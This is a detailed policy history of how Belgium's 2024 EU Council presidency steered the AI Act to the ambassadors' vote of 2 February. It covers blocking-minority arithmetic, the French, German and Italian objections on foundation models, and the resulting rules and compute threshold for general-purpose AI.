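# Belgium's 2024 EU Council presidency and the final adoption of the AI Act

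## The unfinished deal that Belgium inherited

Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union from January to June 2024. In the Council, ministers of the 27 member states adopt EU laws together with the elected European Parliament, and the chair, or presidency, rotates every six months. The draft laws Belgium took over from Spain on 1 January included the Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. Negotiators had announced a political deal on the act in December 2023, but they had not finished writing the text, and the three largest member states would not endorse the text until they had read it.

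The AI Act places stricter duties on AI systems that could do more harm. It bans a short list of uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows "high-risk" uses, in areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and border control, if providers manage risks and check the quality of their data. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. In 2023 most people called these foundation models. *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, a briefing by Francine Cunningham for the law firm Bird & Bird, put the heaviest fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

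### What a presidency can do, and how a law passes

*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) explains that the presidency's formal role is to chair meetings, but that member states have over time added procedural powers to structure the agenda and broker agreements. A presidency therefore has considerable influence over when a file comes up and what the compromise text says, and it negotiates with the Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments.

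The presidency can commit member states' governments only within a mandate from Coreper, the committee of their ambassadors (the ambassadors' deputies handled the AI Act). Coreper sometimes refuses to grant one. On 15 December 2023, it turned down the mandate that Spain had proposed for talks on the Single European Sky, a reform of air traffic management, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024). The presidency also brings no extra votes, and Belgium had 2.61% of the EU's population.

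The AI Act needed the approval of both the Council and the Parliament on an identical text. If they agree on the first pass, the law is adopted "at first reading". Each side first settles its own position, and the two then negotiate in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The Council reached its position unanimously in December 2022 and the Parliament reached its own in June 2023, according to the Belgian presidency's note of 26 January, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Four trilogues between June and October 2023 settled some of the less controversial parts.

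A deal reached in a trilogue is provisional. Coreper next examines the full compromise text and, if enough governments accept it, authorises its chair to write to the Parliament. The letter is in effect a promise that the Council will adopt the text if the Parliament votes for it unchanged. Parliamentary committees vote first, then the full Parliament, and finally the ministers. Coreper's approval does not bind the ministers. EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee (PRC)* notes that the Council alone has the power to decide and can question anything the ambassadors have agreed. But a government that reopened the text after the letter was sent would put the whole first-reading deal at risk.

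### The quarrel over foundation models

The Council and the Parliament entered the trilogues with different positions on general-purpose AI. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose AI systems, the products built on models, that might be put to high-risk uses. The Parliament wanted the law itself to set rules for the underlying models. In autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules only for "high-impact" models.

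France and Germany objected. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2023) reported that at a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries asked Spain to retract the approach, and the Parliament's representatives walked out. It traced the objection to European start-ups such as France's Mistral, which feared that the Act would stifle them.

Eight days later France and Germany, now joined by Italy, circulated an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications. On this view, if the same model is used in a recipe assistant and a tool for screening job applicants, only the second needs heavy rules. For foundation models, the three governments rejected "un-tested norms" and any two-tier scheme,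 and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

That phrase sounds like a contradiction, and little would have been mandatory. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and its limits. The contents would follow developers' own best practice and could include the number of parameters, the intended uses, studies of bias and the results of security testing. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. They could be introduced only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches.

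The Parliament's negotiators answered that a company building a product on somebody else's model could not comply with the Act unless the model's developer handed over technical information. They also argued that some models might pose systemic risks of their own, and wanted binding rules for these models on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. They did not object to a code of conduct in addition to binding rules. At a meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, and the two sides made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

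Spain's written proposal, dated the next day, went further than that reply suggests. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency suggested that all providers of GPAI models should evaluate and document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The draft assigned models to the upper tier partly by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold ten times higher than the final law's. The presidency also answered the joint paper's argument directly in its definition of a systemic-risk model, which said that the outputs of the most capable models "may not be known and understood" at release. If that is right, regulating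 only the applications means waiting until someone discovers what the model can do.

The codes of practice stayed in the proposal, but their purpose changed. A provider could follow an approved code to demonstrate that it met its legal duties, and a provider that declined would have to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Coreper needed two sittings, on 29 November and 1 December, to settle the revised mandate, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023).

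The fifth trilogue opened on 6 December. By the end of the first session, which ran for 22 hours, negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI. Police use of AI took longer to settle. The Parliament wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, and the Council wanted to let police use it. After a break, the talks resumed on 8 December and ended that night, with more than 37 hours of negotiation in total, according to Agence Europe's *AI, high-speed networks and cybersecurity*. The deal let police use live identification for a few listed purposes, including searching for abduction victims and preventing a specific, present terrorist threat.

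The deal kept the two tiers for GPAI models, along with the binding duties. The European Parliament's press statement on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, adds that providers of systemic-risk models may rely on codes of practice until harmonised European standards exist. France, Germany and Italy had proposed such codes as a substitute for legal rules, but the deal made them a way of complying with those rules. The three countries had lost on the main point, which helps explain what their representatives did a week later.

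### The state of the file on 1 January 2024

On 15 December the Spanish presidency reported to Coreper on the trilogue. Cunningham writes that France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the agreement there because they had not seen a final text, and that their representatives also had reservations about the compromise itself. Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) adds Poland to these countries. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the December deal merely a "step" and promised to keep negotiating the details in the interests of innovators and national security.

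The official record of this meeting lists only a "Presidency debriefing" on the AI Act, with no vote, and Coreper heard the same kind of debriefing on ten other files that day. Where a finished text existed, as it did for a regulation on methane emissions, the committee confirmed it and authorised the letter to the Parliament, but the AI Act had no finished text yet. The refusal had no legal effect, though it was a warning to Belgium that the largest governments regarded the substance as still open.

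Belgium took over a set of political compromises that drafters still had to turn into law. They had to complete the articles, which are the binding rules, and match the recitals to them. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles in an EU law. Because they guide interpretation, a government that has lost an argument over an article can try to get part of what it wanted through the recitals. Lawyer-linguists would then need several weeks to check the text and align it across the EU's 24 official languages.

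### Who could have blocked the law

According to the Council of the EU's guide *Qualified majority*, a law like the AI Act passes if at least 15 of the 27 member states vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them.

*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (Council of the EU, 2023) gives the population shares in force from 1 January 2024 as 18.72% for Germany, 15.11% for France and 13.25% for Italy. Their combined 47.08% was far more than the share needed to block a proposal, but under the four-state rule they also needed one more country, which could be any member state, even Malta with 0.12%. The three therefore could not form a blocking minority on their own, contrary to the view of Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, cited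 by GZERO Media (2023).

| Governments withholding a yes | States | Share of population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 47.08% | No, one state short |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.20% | Yes |
| France, Germany, Italy, Poland | 4 | 55.45% | Yes |
| France, Italy | 2 | 28.36% | No |
| France, Italy, Poland | 3 | 36.73% | No, one state short |
| France, Italy, Romania, Netherlands | 4 | 36.58% | Yes |

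Whether Poland belongs on the list for 15 December matters because, if Axios is right, the governments holding out that day could have stopped the law by holding out to the end.

The outcome also depended on Germany. Without it, France and Italy would have needed at least two more states and a further 6.64% of the population. Poland and any fourth state would have been enough, as would Romania and the Netherlands. With Romania and Czechia, the group would have been about 19,000 people short. Without Italy as well, France would have needed almost 20 percentage points from other states, and adding both Spain and Poland would have brought it only to 34.15%.

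An abstention in effect counts as a vote against, since both conditions depend on votes in favour. A government that disliked the text but did not want to be blamed for its defeat could abstain, with the same effect as voting no. Belgium therefore needed enough governments to vote in favour, and persuading France or Germany to abstain would not have helped.

Presidencies routinely make this kind of calculation. According to *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, negotiators mainly want to know whether a blocking minority exists, and a presidency proposes adoption once it is satisfied that none does. Ministers who expect to lose tend to join the majority. The calculation therefore matters even when the final vote is lopsided, and a unanimous result need not mean that everyone was content.

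### The election deadline

The European elections were due on 6–9 June 2024, and the Parliament's last sessions before them were in April. If the Parliament had not voted by then, the AI Act would have gone to newly elected members. IAPP estimated a likely delay of a year or more, under a Hungarian Council presidency, a new Commission and perhaps a very different Parliament. Belgium was also due to hold federal and regional elections on 9 June.

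The deadline gave Belgium a reason to refuse any change big enough to require another trilogue. It also gave some leverage to a government close to forming a blocking minority, because delay alone might have prevented the Act's adoption.

The *Programme* of the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU mentions the law in one sentence, which promises to "strive to finalise any remaining work on the AI Act". It uses nearly the same wording for the directive on corporate due diligence and the reform of industrial design rights, so the sentence suggests no special ambition for AI. The surrounding passage stresses algorithmic transparency and the protection of virtual identity but does not mention foundation models. Mathieu Michel, Secretary of State for Digitalisation, was responsible for the file in the Belgian government.

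Cunningham counted back from April, allowing time for the lawyer-linguists and the votes in the Parliament, and estimated that a final draft was needed by early February at the latest. That left Belgium about five weeks, and it held technical meetings throughout January.

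## January 2024: completing the text and winning the ambassadors' vote

Technical talks on the recitals resumed on 9 January, now chaired by Belgium. Negotiators moved quickly through the less controversial ones, such as those on governance and on sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing new AI systems), because officials had prepared them in informal meetings. eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a digest from the German internet industry association, listed two more technical trilogues for the following week, a finished text by 22 January, a working party on 24 January and the ambassadors' vote on 2 February. Several governments already thought this schedule left too little time to review the text fully.

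Germany meanwhile approached France and Italy about a joint position on foundation models. According to the consultancy Publyon's newsletter, *Digital Policy Update* (2024), it was unclear whether the three wanted to block the law or win concessions, and none had yet circulated a proposal to change the text. Publyon expected Germany to abstain at worst, and wrongly thought this would rule out a blocking minority, when an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

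The presidency sent the text to the delegations on the afternoon of Sunday 21 January. The next day Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the Brussels news site Euractiv, published it as an 892-page table that compared the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement in four columns. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament, posted a consolidated version of 258 pages, as IAPP reported. Companies and campaigners could read the text about a day after the governments received it.

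On 24 January the presidency presented the text as final to the Telecom Working Party, where national officials examine digital files before the ambassadors do. The officials had had two working days to read it. According to Bertuzzi (2024), most member states kept reservations because they had not had time to analyse the text fully. A reservation withholds a government's agreement without rejecting the text. Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, adds that several delegations asked for clarification on open source, exemptions and the date of entry into force. Several also warned that inconsistent definitions could cause legal uncertainty. Some governments wanted a narrower mandate for the AI Office, the Commission department that would supervise GPAI models. The Commission formally set up the office the same day.

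### The presidency's note to the ambassadors

On 26 January the presidency sent Coreper the compromise text with a ten-page covering note, document 5662/24. The presidency wrote the note to persuade the ambassadors to approve the text, and expected them to ask first whether the Council had won or lost. In 11 of the 14 points, the presidency compared the outcome with a position the Council had already taken.

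The presidency usually compared the agreed text with the revised mandate of 1 December 2023, which Coreper had approved a week before the deal. This made the Council's losses look small, because the revised mandate already included concessions to the Parliament. On banned practices, for example, the presidency could tell ambassadors that they had already accepted all the changes except a slight rewording of the ban on predictive policing.

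The presidency usually presented each new Council concession alongside what the Council had gained. On policing, the Council had kept every exception in its revised mandate. Police could still, in some circumstances, use a high-risk system that had not gone through a conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. In exchange, the Council agreed that data protection authorities, or other bodies that meet the conditions of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, would supervise high-risk systems in policing. The Council also kept an urgency procedure that let police proceed without a judge's authorisation. In return, it accepted Commission control over the authorisation process, a provision it had deleted in its 2022 position.

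The presidency described the fundamental rights impact assessment as a "light version" of the obligation and "relatively easy to comply with". The duty requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess how those systems might affect people's rights. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers for certain uses. They need to assess only what other legal duties, such as data protection assessments, do not already cover, and the AI Office will give them a template questionnaire. The presidency's description was reassuring for a finance or interior ministry, but a reader who wanted strong protection of rights could take it as an admission that the duty was weak.

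The largest fine, for banned practices, rose from the mandate's 6.5% of annual turnover to 7%, while the alternative fixed amount stayed at €35 million. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would rise from €65 million to €70 million. The fines for most other breaches ended slightly below the Council's position, so the presidency could present the chapter on penalties as roughly even.

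| Subject | What the Council kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the Act | Later references to risk cover only health, safety and fundamental rights | A general mention of democracy, the rule of law and the environment in Article 1 |
| High-risk systems in policing | All the exceptions in the revised mandate | Supervision by data protection authorities or equivalent bodies |
| Urgent police use | No judge's authorisation needed | Commission control of the authorisation process |
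| Fines | Slightly lower amounts for most breaches | 7% instead of 6.5% for banned practices |

The presidency had to defend one departure from the Council's position as well as report it. Public authorities already using high-risk systems would have four years to make them comply, whereas the Council had wanted the duty to begin only when a system was substantially modified. The presidency told ambassadors that the difference was small because a system was "highly unlikely" to go four years without such a modification, but it offered no evidence for this forecast.

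The presidency's note also bore out much of a complaint about facial recognition in recorded footage. German members of the European Parliament had complained that late revisions would let police use it without a judge's consent, Tech Monitor reported. The note listed the authorisation requirement as a safeguard, but by its own description an administrative authority could authorise the use instead of a judge, subject to later judicial review, and could do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

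The presidency asked ambassadors to endorse the annexed text and to authorise the usual letter promising the Parliament that the Council would accept the same text, subject only to corrections by the lawyer-linguists. The Parliament needed this promise because it had to vote first. A government could not endorse the text while rejecting a single article, because the promise covered the whole package.

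### A yes-or-no choice

Bertuzzi described the presidency's approach as "take-it-or-leave-it". Governments tried informally to influence the recitals while the technical work went on, but they could gain little because the binding articles were already closed. Belgium refused requests for significant changes because these might have jeopardised the Parliament's agreement. It also kept the vote on 2 February, although France tried to delay it.

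Besides extra reading time, France wanted to reopen the trilogue, a French official told Politico, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why EU lawmakers won’t allow the AI Act to fall*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) wrote on 26 January that France was exploring whether it could block or delay the vote to win more concessions, particularly on foundation models, but had not found enough allies.

Belgium's refusal was believable because it could not have granted these requests alone. Any change to an article needed the consent of the Parliament, which was united behind binding rules for the most powerful models. A presidency with more time might have tested that unity, but Belgium could cite the election deadline as the reason for its inflexibility.

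Opinions differed on whether the schedule was too tight. A Council official told Tech Monitor that two weeks with a text before a Coreper vote was "exceptionally long" compared with earlier laws, and that all parties had agreed to the plan in December. The interval was 12 days, nine of them working days. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the Act for the German Chancellery before joining Boston Consulting Group, called the schedule "incredibly tight". She pointed to countries such as Germany, where each minister runs their own department. In such governments, several ministries must read and agree on a text before the ambassador can take a position.

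The official was comparing the AI Act, which ran to 258 pages, with ordinary files, few of which are that long. But delegations already knew much of the text, because they had worked on the Council's own position since 2021 and had approved the revised mandate in December. The complaint about time is convincing for the meeting of 24 January, when officials had to concentrate on the key articles. It is weaker for 2 February, and it hardly applies to France, which had objected to the rules on foundation models before the text existed.

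The case for speed rested on the election deadline. Pinsent Masons warned that newly elected members might reopen the law instead of ratifying it, and that countries might meanwhile pass their own AI laws, leaving companies with different rules in each market. These risks were serious, but a short postponement would not necessarily have caused them. According to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), EU officials saw "no chance" that the text would fail, whether the vote came on 2 February or later that month. If they were right, Belgium could have given delegations another week or two, though the lawyer-linguists would have had less time before the Parliament's vote, provisionally due on 10–11 April.

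Bertuzzi reports that the presidency also kept the timetable tight to limit last-minute lobbying. Another two weeks would have given officials in small ministries more time to study the text, but it would also have given France time to look for partners. Belgium accepted less scrutiny to reduce that risk.

### Why the opposition dissolved

The outcome was still uncertain a few days before the vote. On 30 January, Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council attempts to reassure other Member States* (2024) reported that several governments had not ruled out withholding their support for the text. Germany settled its position the same day.

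The German dispute was within the governing coalition. The ministries for economic affairs and justice led on the AI Act, but Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, opposed the trilogue compromise. Wissing belonged to the Free Democrats (FDP), a business-friendly junior partner in the coalition. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), he dropped his opposition on 30 January, and the two lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Bertuzzi attributes the change to Wissing's isolation among his coalition partners.

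Wissing also lacked the AI industry's full support. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of about 450 German AI companies, criticised the text, particularly its definition of AI. But it warned that rejection could do more damage, because elections and the formation of a new Commission might leave companies uncertain for months about the rules for their products. It questioned whether sending a political signal justified that risk. The association wanted the law corrected quickly after adoption, which was close to the position Germany took on 30 January.

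Wissing called the result a "workable compromise" and said he had campaigned "until the very end" for rules friendlier to innovation, according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). It is less clear what he gained. He claimed improvements for small and medium-sized companies, as Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence*. According to IAPP, his spokesman told Politico that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to the use of AI in medical devices. Such a request does not change the law, and a source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes to the text. Wissing most likely lost the argument in Berlin and received assurances about how Germany and the Commission would apply the Act.

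Germany's decision removed the most plausible way to form a blocking minority. Italy had less reason than the others to keep opposing the agreement. It had no leading AI start-up to protect, and in 2024 it chaired the G7, the group of large advanced economies, with AI among its main topics. Bertuzzi writes that the Italian government disliked the agreement but wanted to avoid a public quarrel while chairing the G7. After the vote, Alessio Butti, the Italian undersecretary for innovation, praised his government's "decisive contribution" to the agreement, according to Briganti (2024), of the news agency ANSA.

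France was then the last holdout, and its government was divided. The economy ministry was critical of the deal, but the culture ministry opposed that line because it worried about the rights of authors and artists whose work is used as training data. The interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for police, which the presidency had highlighted in its note. Belgium's defence of the Council's mandate on policing may therefore have helped it on foundation models too, by giving one powerful French ministry a reason to support the law.

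On the day of the vote, an EU diplomatic source said that France would back the Act subject to "strict conditions" on trade secrets, the administrative burden on high-risk systems and room for competitive European models, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2024). Because the text was closed, France could pursue these conditions only by influencing how the Commission applied the law. The Commission would have to issue about 20 pieces of secondary legislation, which gave France opportunities to do so. The economy ministry said that France had changed its position "because we have been heard", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. By then France could not have stopped the law without new allies.

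### The vote of 2 February

Coreper considered the AI Act as item 17 of its agenda. The Council of the EU recorded that the committee confirmed agreement on the final compromise text and authorised its chair to write to the Parliament. The record gives no vote count, but Denmark's digital minister told the Danish parliament in *Orientering om aftale om forordning om kunstig intelligens* that the ambassadors had approved the text unanimously (Bjerre, 2024). The letter went out the same day, and the European Parliament (2024) cited the Council's undertaking "by letter of 2 February 2024" when it later adopted its position.

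Austria, Slovakia and the Commission attached statements to the minutes. A statement lets a government record a concern or an interpretation while still voting yes, and leaves the text unchanged. Austria's statement covered data protection and police use of biometric identification, and the Commission's dealt with how it would apply the law.

The Slovak Republic (2024) encouraged the Commission to clarify further what counts as an AI system, in line with the work of international bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition the negotiators had drawn on. The definition matters because the Act's rules for AI systems don't apply to software outside it. The presidency had told ambassadors that the definition did not cover simpler traditional software and that the Commission would issue guidelines. Slovakia, like the German AI companies, evidently thought the boundary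 was still unclear.

Slovakia also declared that the Act does not prevent member states from regulating people's use of AI for purely personal purposes in national law, as long as no other EU law already does so. An EU regulation that harmonises rules can limit what national parliaments may add, so Slovakia wanted its reading on record before the Act took effect.

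## The rules for general-purpose AI models: what was kept and what was conceded

The text that the ambassadors approved on 2 February places duties on the provider of every general-purpose AI model, and stricter ones on providers of models that pose systemic risk. France had objected mainly to these rules. According to Agence Europe, it agreed to the text after obtaining regular updates to the threshold for the stricter duties, and protection for trade secrets in the training data summaries that developers must publish. Most of what France claimed to have obtained was already in the December deal.

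### What providers have to do

Drafters had squeezed the new articles in between existing ones, and they renumbered them before the law's adoption.

| Final article | Draft article | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 52a | Which models pose systemic risk |
| 52 | 52b | Notifying, contesting and designating such models |
| 53 | 52c | Duties for all GPAI providers |
| 54 | 52ca | EU representatives for foreign providers |
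| 55 | 52d | Extra duties for systemic-risk models |
| 56 | 52e | Codes of practice |
| 101 | 72a | Fines for GPAI providers |
| 111(3) | 83(3) | Extra time for models already on the market |
| 113 | 85 | Dates of application |

In the Council of the EU text of 26 January, Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and to give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data, and must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

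Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. The law firm Allen & Overy found the same arrangement in the version that leaked in January (*EU AI Act key changes in the recently leaked text*).

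The copyright duty applies wherever a model was trained, so that a company cannot gain an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere. The AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but it does not go through the data work by work.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The recitals' examples of systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control.

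Some of the rules for developers below the threshold were lighter than those the Council had been ready to accept. In a Council note of 28 November 2023, Spain had proposed that every GPAI provider should evaluate its model to a recognised standard and make its output detectable as AI-generated. By January, the duty to evaluate applied only to the upper tier, and the list of duties for model providers no longer included marking output.

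Codes of practice lost legal weight. Under Spain's proposal, a provider that followed an approved code would have enjoyed a presumption of conformity, so authorities would have assumed it was complying. A provider outside the code could have relied on "self- or co-regulatory instruments" instead. The January text reserves the presumption for European harmonised standards and drops the mention of self-regulation, which was all that remained of what France, Germany and Italy had asked for in November. Providers may still use a code until a standard exists. If no adequate code is ready in time, the Commission can impose common rules.

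### The AI Office and the grace periods

National authorities supervise AI systems under the Act, but the Commission supervises GPAI models itself, through the AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to take corrective measures. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may be dangerous. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

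*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) presents these rules as a shift from reacting to technology towards governing it in advance, and adds that their success depends on effective enforcement. The duties would apply from 2 August 2025, 12 months after the law entered into force, but the text postponed the Commission's power to impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models placed on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

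This last period only delays compliance. Most high-risk AI systems already in use must comply only if their design changes significantly, whereas an old GPAI model must comply even if its provider never changes it.

### The threshold

In principle, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since nobody can measure this fully before release, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

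*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, reports that negotiators had debated figures between 10^21 and 10^26. The Council's mandate was at the top of this range, and the presidency told ambassadors that the Parliament had initially wanted a figure below 10^25.

A common rule of thumb shows what the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 means in practice:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

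Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
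| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The larger model's training compute is almost four times the agreed threshold but only 38% of the Council's 10^26. Its developer must therefore meet all the duties in Article 55 under the final law, but none would have applied automatically under the Council's threshold. At the bottom of the range, a threshold of 10^21 would have covered a model with one billion parameters trained on about 170 billion tokens.

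The smaller model in the table would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data could also push it over, because both count towards the "cumulative" computation in the January text. Spain's November draft did not include the word "cumulative".

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers may learn this before training ends, because they plan in advance how much computing power they will use. The provider can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

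The Council's mandate was stricter in one respect. Spain had proposed a second presumption, for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, regardless of how much computation they had used. In the January text, the number of business users no longer places a model in the upper tier automatically and is only one of the criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model.

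France thought the 10^25 threshold was too low. There were respectable technical reasons to revisit it, but not all of them supported raising it. Ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as hardware gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. But *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also pointed to smaller models that outperformed larger ones after training on more and better data. Such models can be highly capable and still fall below the threshold, and raising it would exclude more of them.

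### What France obtained

The power to update the threshold existed before France began bargaining in January. Spain had included it in its November proposal, and according to the same analysis, the negotiators had agreed by December that the Commission could amend the threshold.

The wording did become firmer. Spain had written that the Commission "is empowered" to update the thresholds. In the January text the Commission "shall" amend them "when necessary", and the presidency told ambassadors that the Commission would be "obliged" to do so. If French pressure brought this change, the gain was real but small, because the article sets no interval for updates and leaves the Commission to judge when one is necessary. The final Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, keeps both the duty and the 10^25 threshold.

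A legal correction also gave member states less control over the number. Spain had wanted the Commission to update it through implementing acts, on which a committee of national representatives votes. The presidency explained in its January note that the law allowed only delegated acts. The Commission adopts these itself, and the Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. France can comment on a draft delegated act, but it would need a qualified majority in the Council to stop one, and it cannot make the Commission propose one. A source told Agence Europe that France would have to give "close attention" to how the Commission drafted these acts.

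The treatment of trade secrets changed in a similar way. Spain's November draft protected them in the information that providers give to companies building on their models, but not in the public summary. During the trilogue, negotiators extended this protection to the summary. On 7 December the digital-rights think tank Open Future, in *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relayed a Euractiv report that the summary would be "without prejudice of trade secrets".

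| Point | Spain's proposal, 28 November | Trilogue deal, December | Presidency's text, 26 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Updating it | Commission may, by implementing act | Commission may, by delegated act | Commission must when necessary, by delegated act |
| Trade secrets in the public summary | No mention | "Without prejudice" to them | A recital asks for "due account" of them |

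To strike the balance, the January recital, number 107 in the final law, says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. A provider might list the main databases it used and describe its other sources in a few paragraphs. Agence Europe reported that Paris had secured the mention of business secrecy in this recital, and France may well have influenced the wording. But the principle dated from about eight weeks before the vote, and the article itself still contains no exception for trade secrets in the summary.

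### The Commission's statement

France also obtained a promise outside the Act's text. The European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work*, which accompanied the vote, contained commitments on three subjects that had worried governments.

The Commission would set up an expert group of national authorities to help write guidance on how the Act fits with existing product-safety law, including the rules on medical devices that had worried Germany. The AI Office would provide a template for training-data summaries, with detailed guidance, to balance the protection of trade secrets against copyright holders' ability to enforce their rights. Finally, the Commission promised to support innovation and ensure a "flexible and future-proof legal framework", including by "tak[ing] into account" how quickly the performance of GPAI models was evolving when it updated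 the parameters for them.

Nearly all of this repeated duties already in the text. The statement contained no new figure for the threshold, no date for a review, and no commitment by the Commission to raise the number. It ended with a confirmation that member states may pass stricter laws on biometric identification, which was meant to reassure governments whose concerns were very different from France's.

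When ministers adopted the law in May, France restated the February commitments in its own terms, which did not bind the Commission. Its statement, recorded in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), repeated the Commission's promise of flexibility but added that the rules should be "amended and updated as necessary". The Commission had referred to updating only the parameters for GPAI models. France also wrote of avoiding "any unnecessary administrative burden", where the Commission had referred to avoiding duplicate procedures.

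Accounts of the French vote differ. The economy ministry said it had been heard, and a source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the accompanying declaration allowed "some of us to have our wishes met". Open Future, in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), wrote that France "backed down" on its two remaining objections, which concerned the breadth of the training-data summary and the level of the threshold.

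Open Future's account fits the text better, because the threshold stayed at 10^25 and the summary stayed compulsory. The ministry's account is more persuasive as a description of what France hoped to do next. France was already offering to host the AI Office, and it had a written statement to hold the Commission to, though the statement's value depended on what the Commission did with it.

### What became of the promises

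The Commission published the promised template in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). In January 2025, France had again asked for a balance between trade secrets and copyright. Its language was cautious because its culture and economy ministries still disagreed, according to Bertuzzi and Comte's *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025).

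The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, with parts on transparency, copyright and security, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, as the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) noted in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* reports that the AI Office would not penalise signatories for incomplete implementation in the first year if they acted in good faith.

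Belgium voted against the code on 31 July 2025. Vanessa Matz, by then the federal minister for digitalisation, said it gave too few guarantees on copyright, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. Belgium had proposed a simpler opt-out and fair compensation for rights holders, and a ban on gathering data from websites that distribute illegal content. The code still passed, and by then 26 companies had signed it, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Meta refused.

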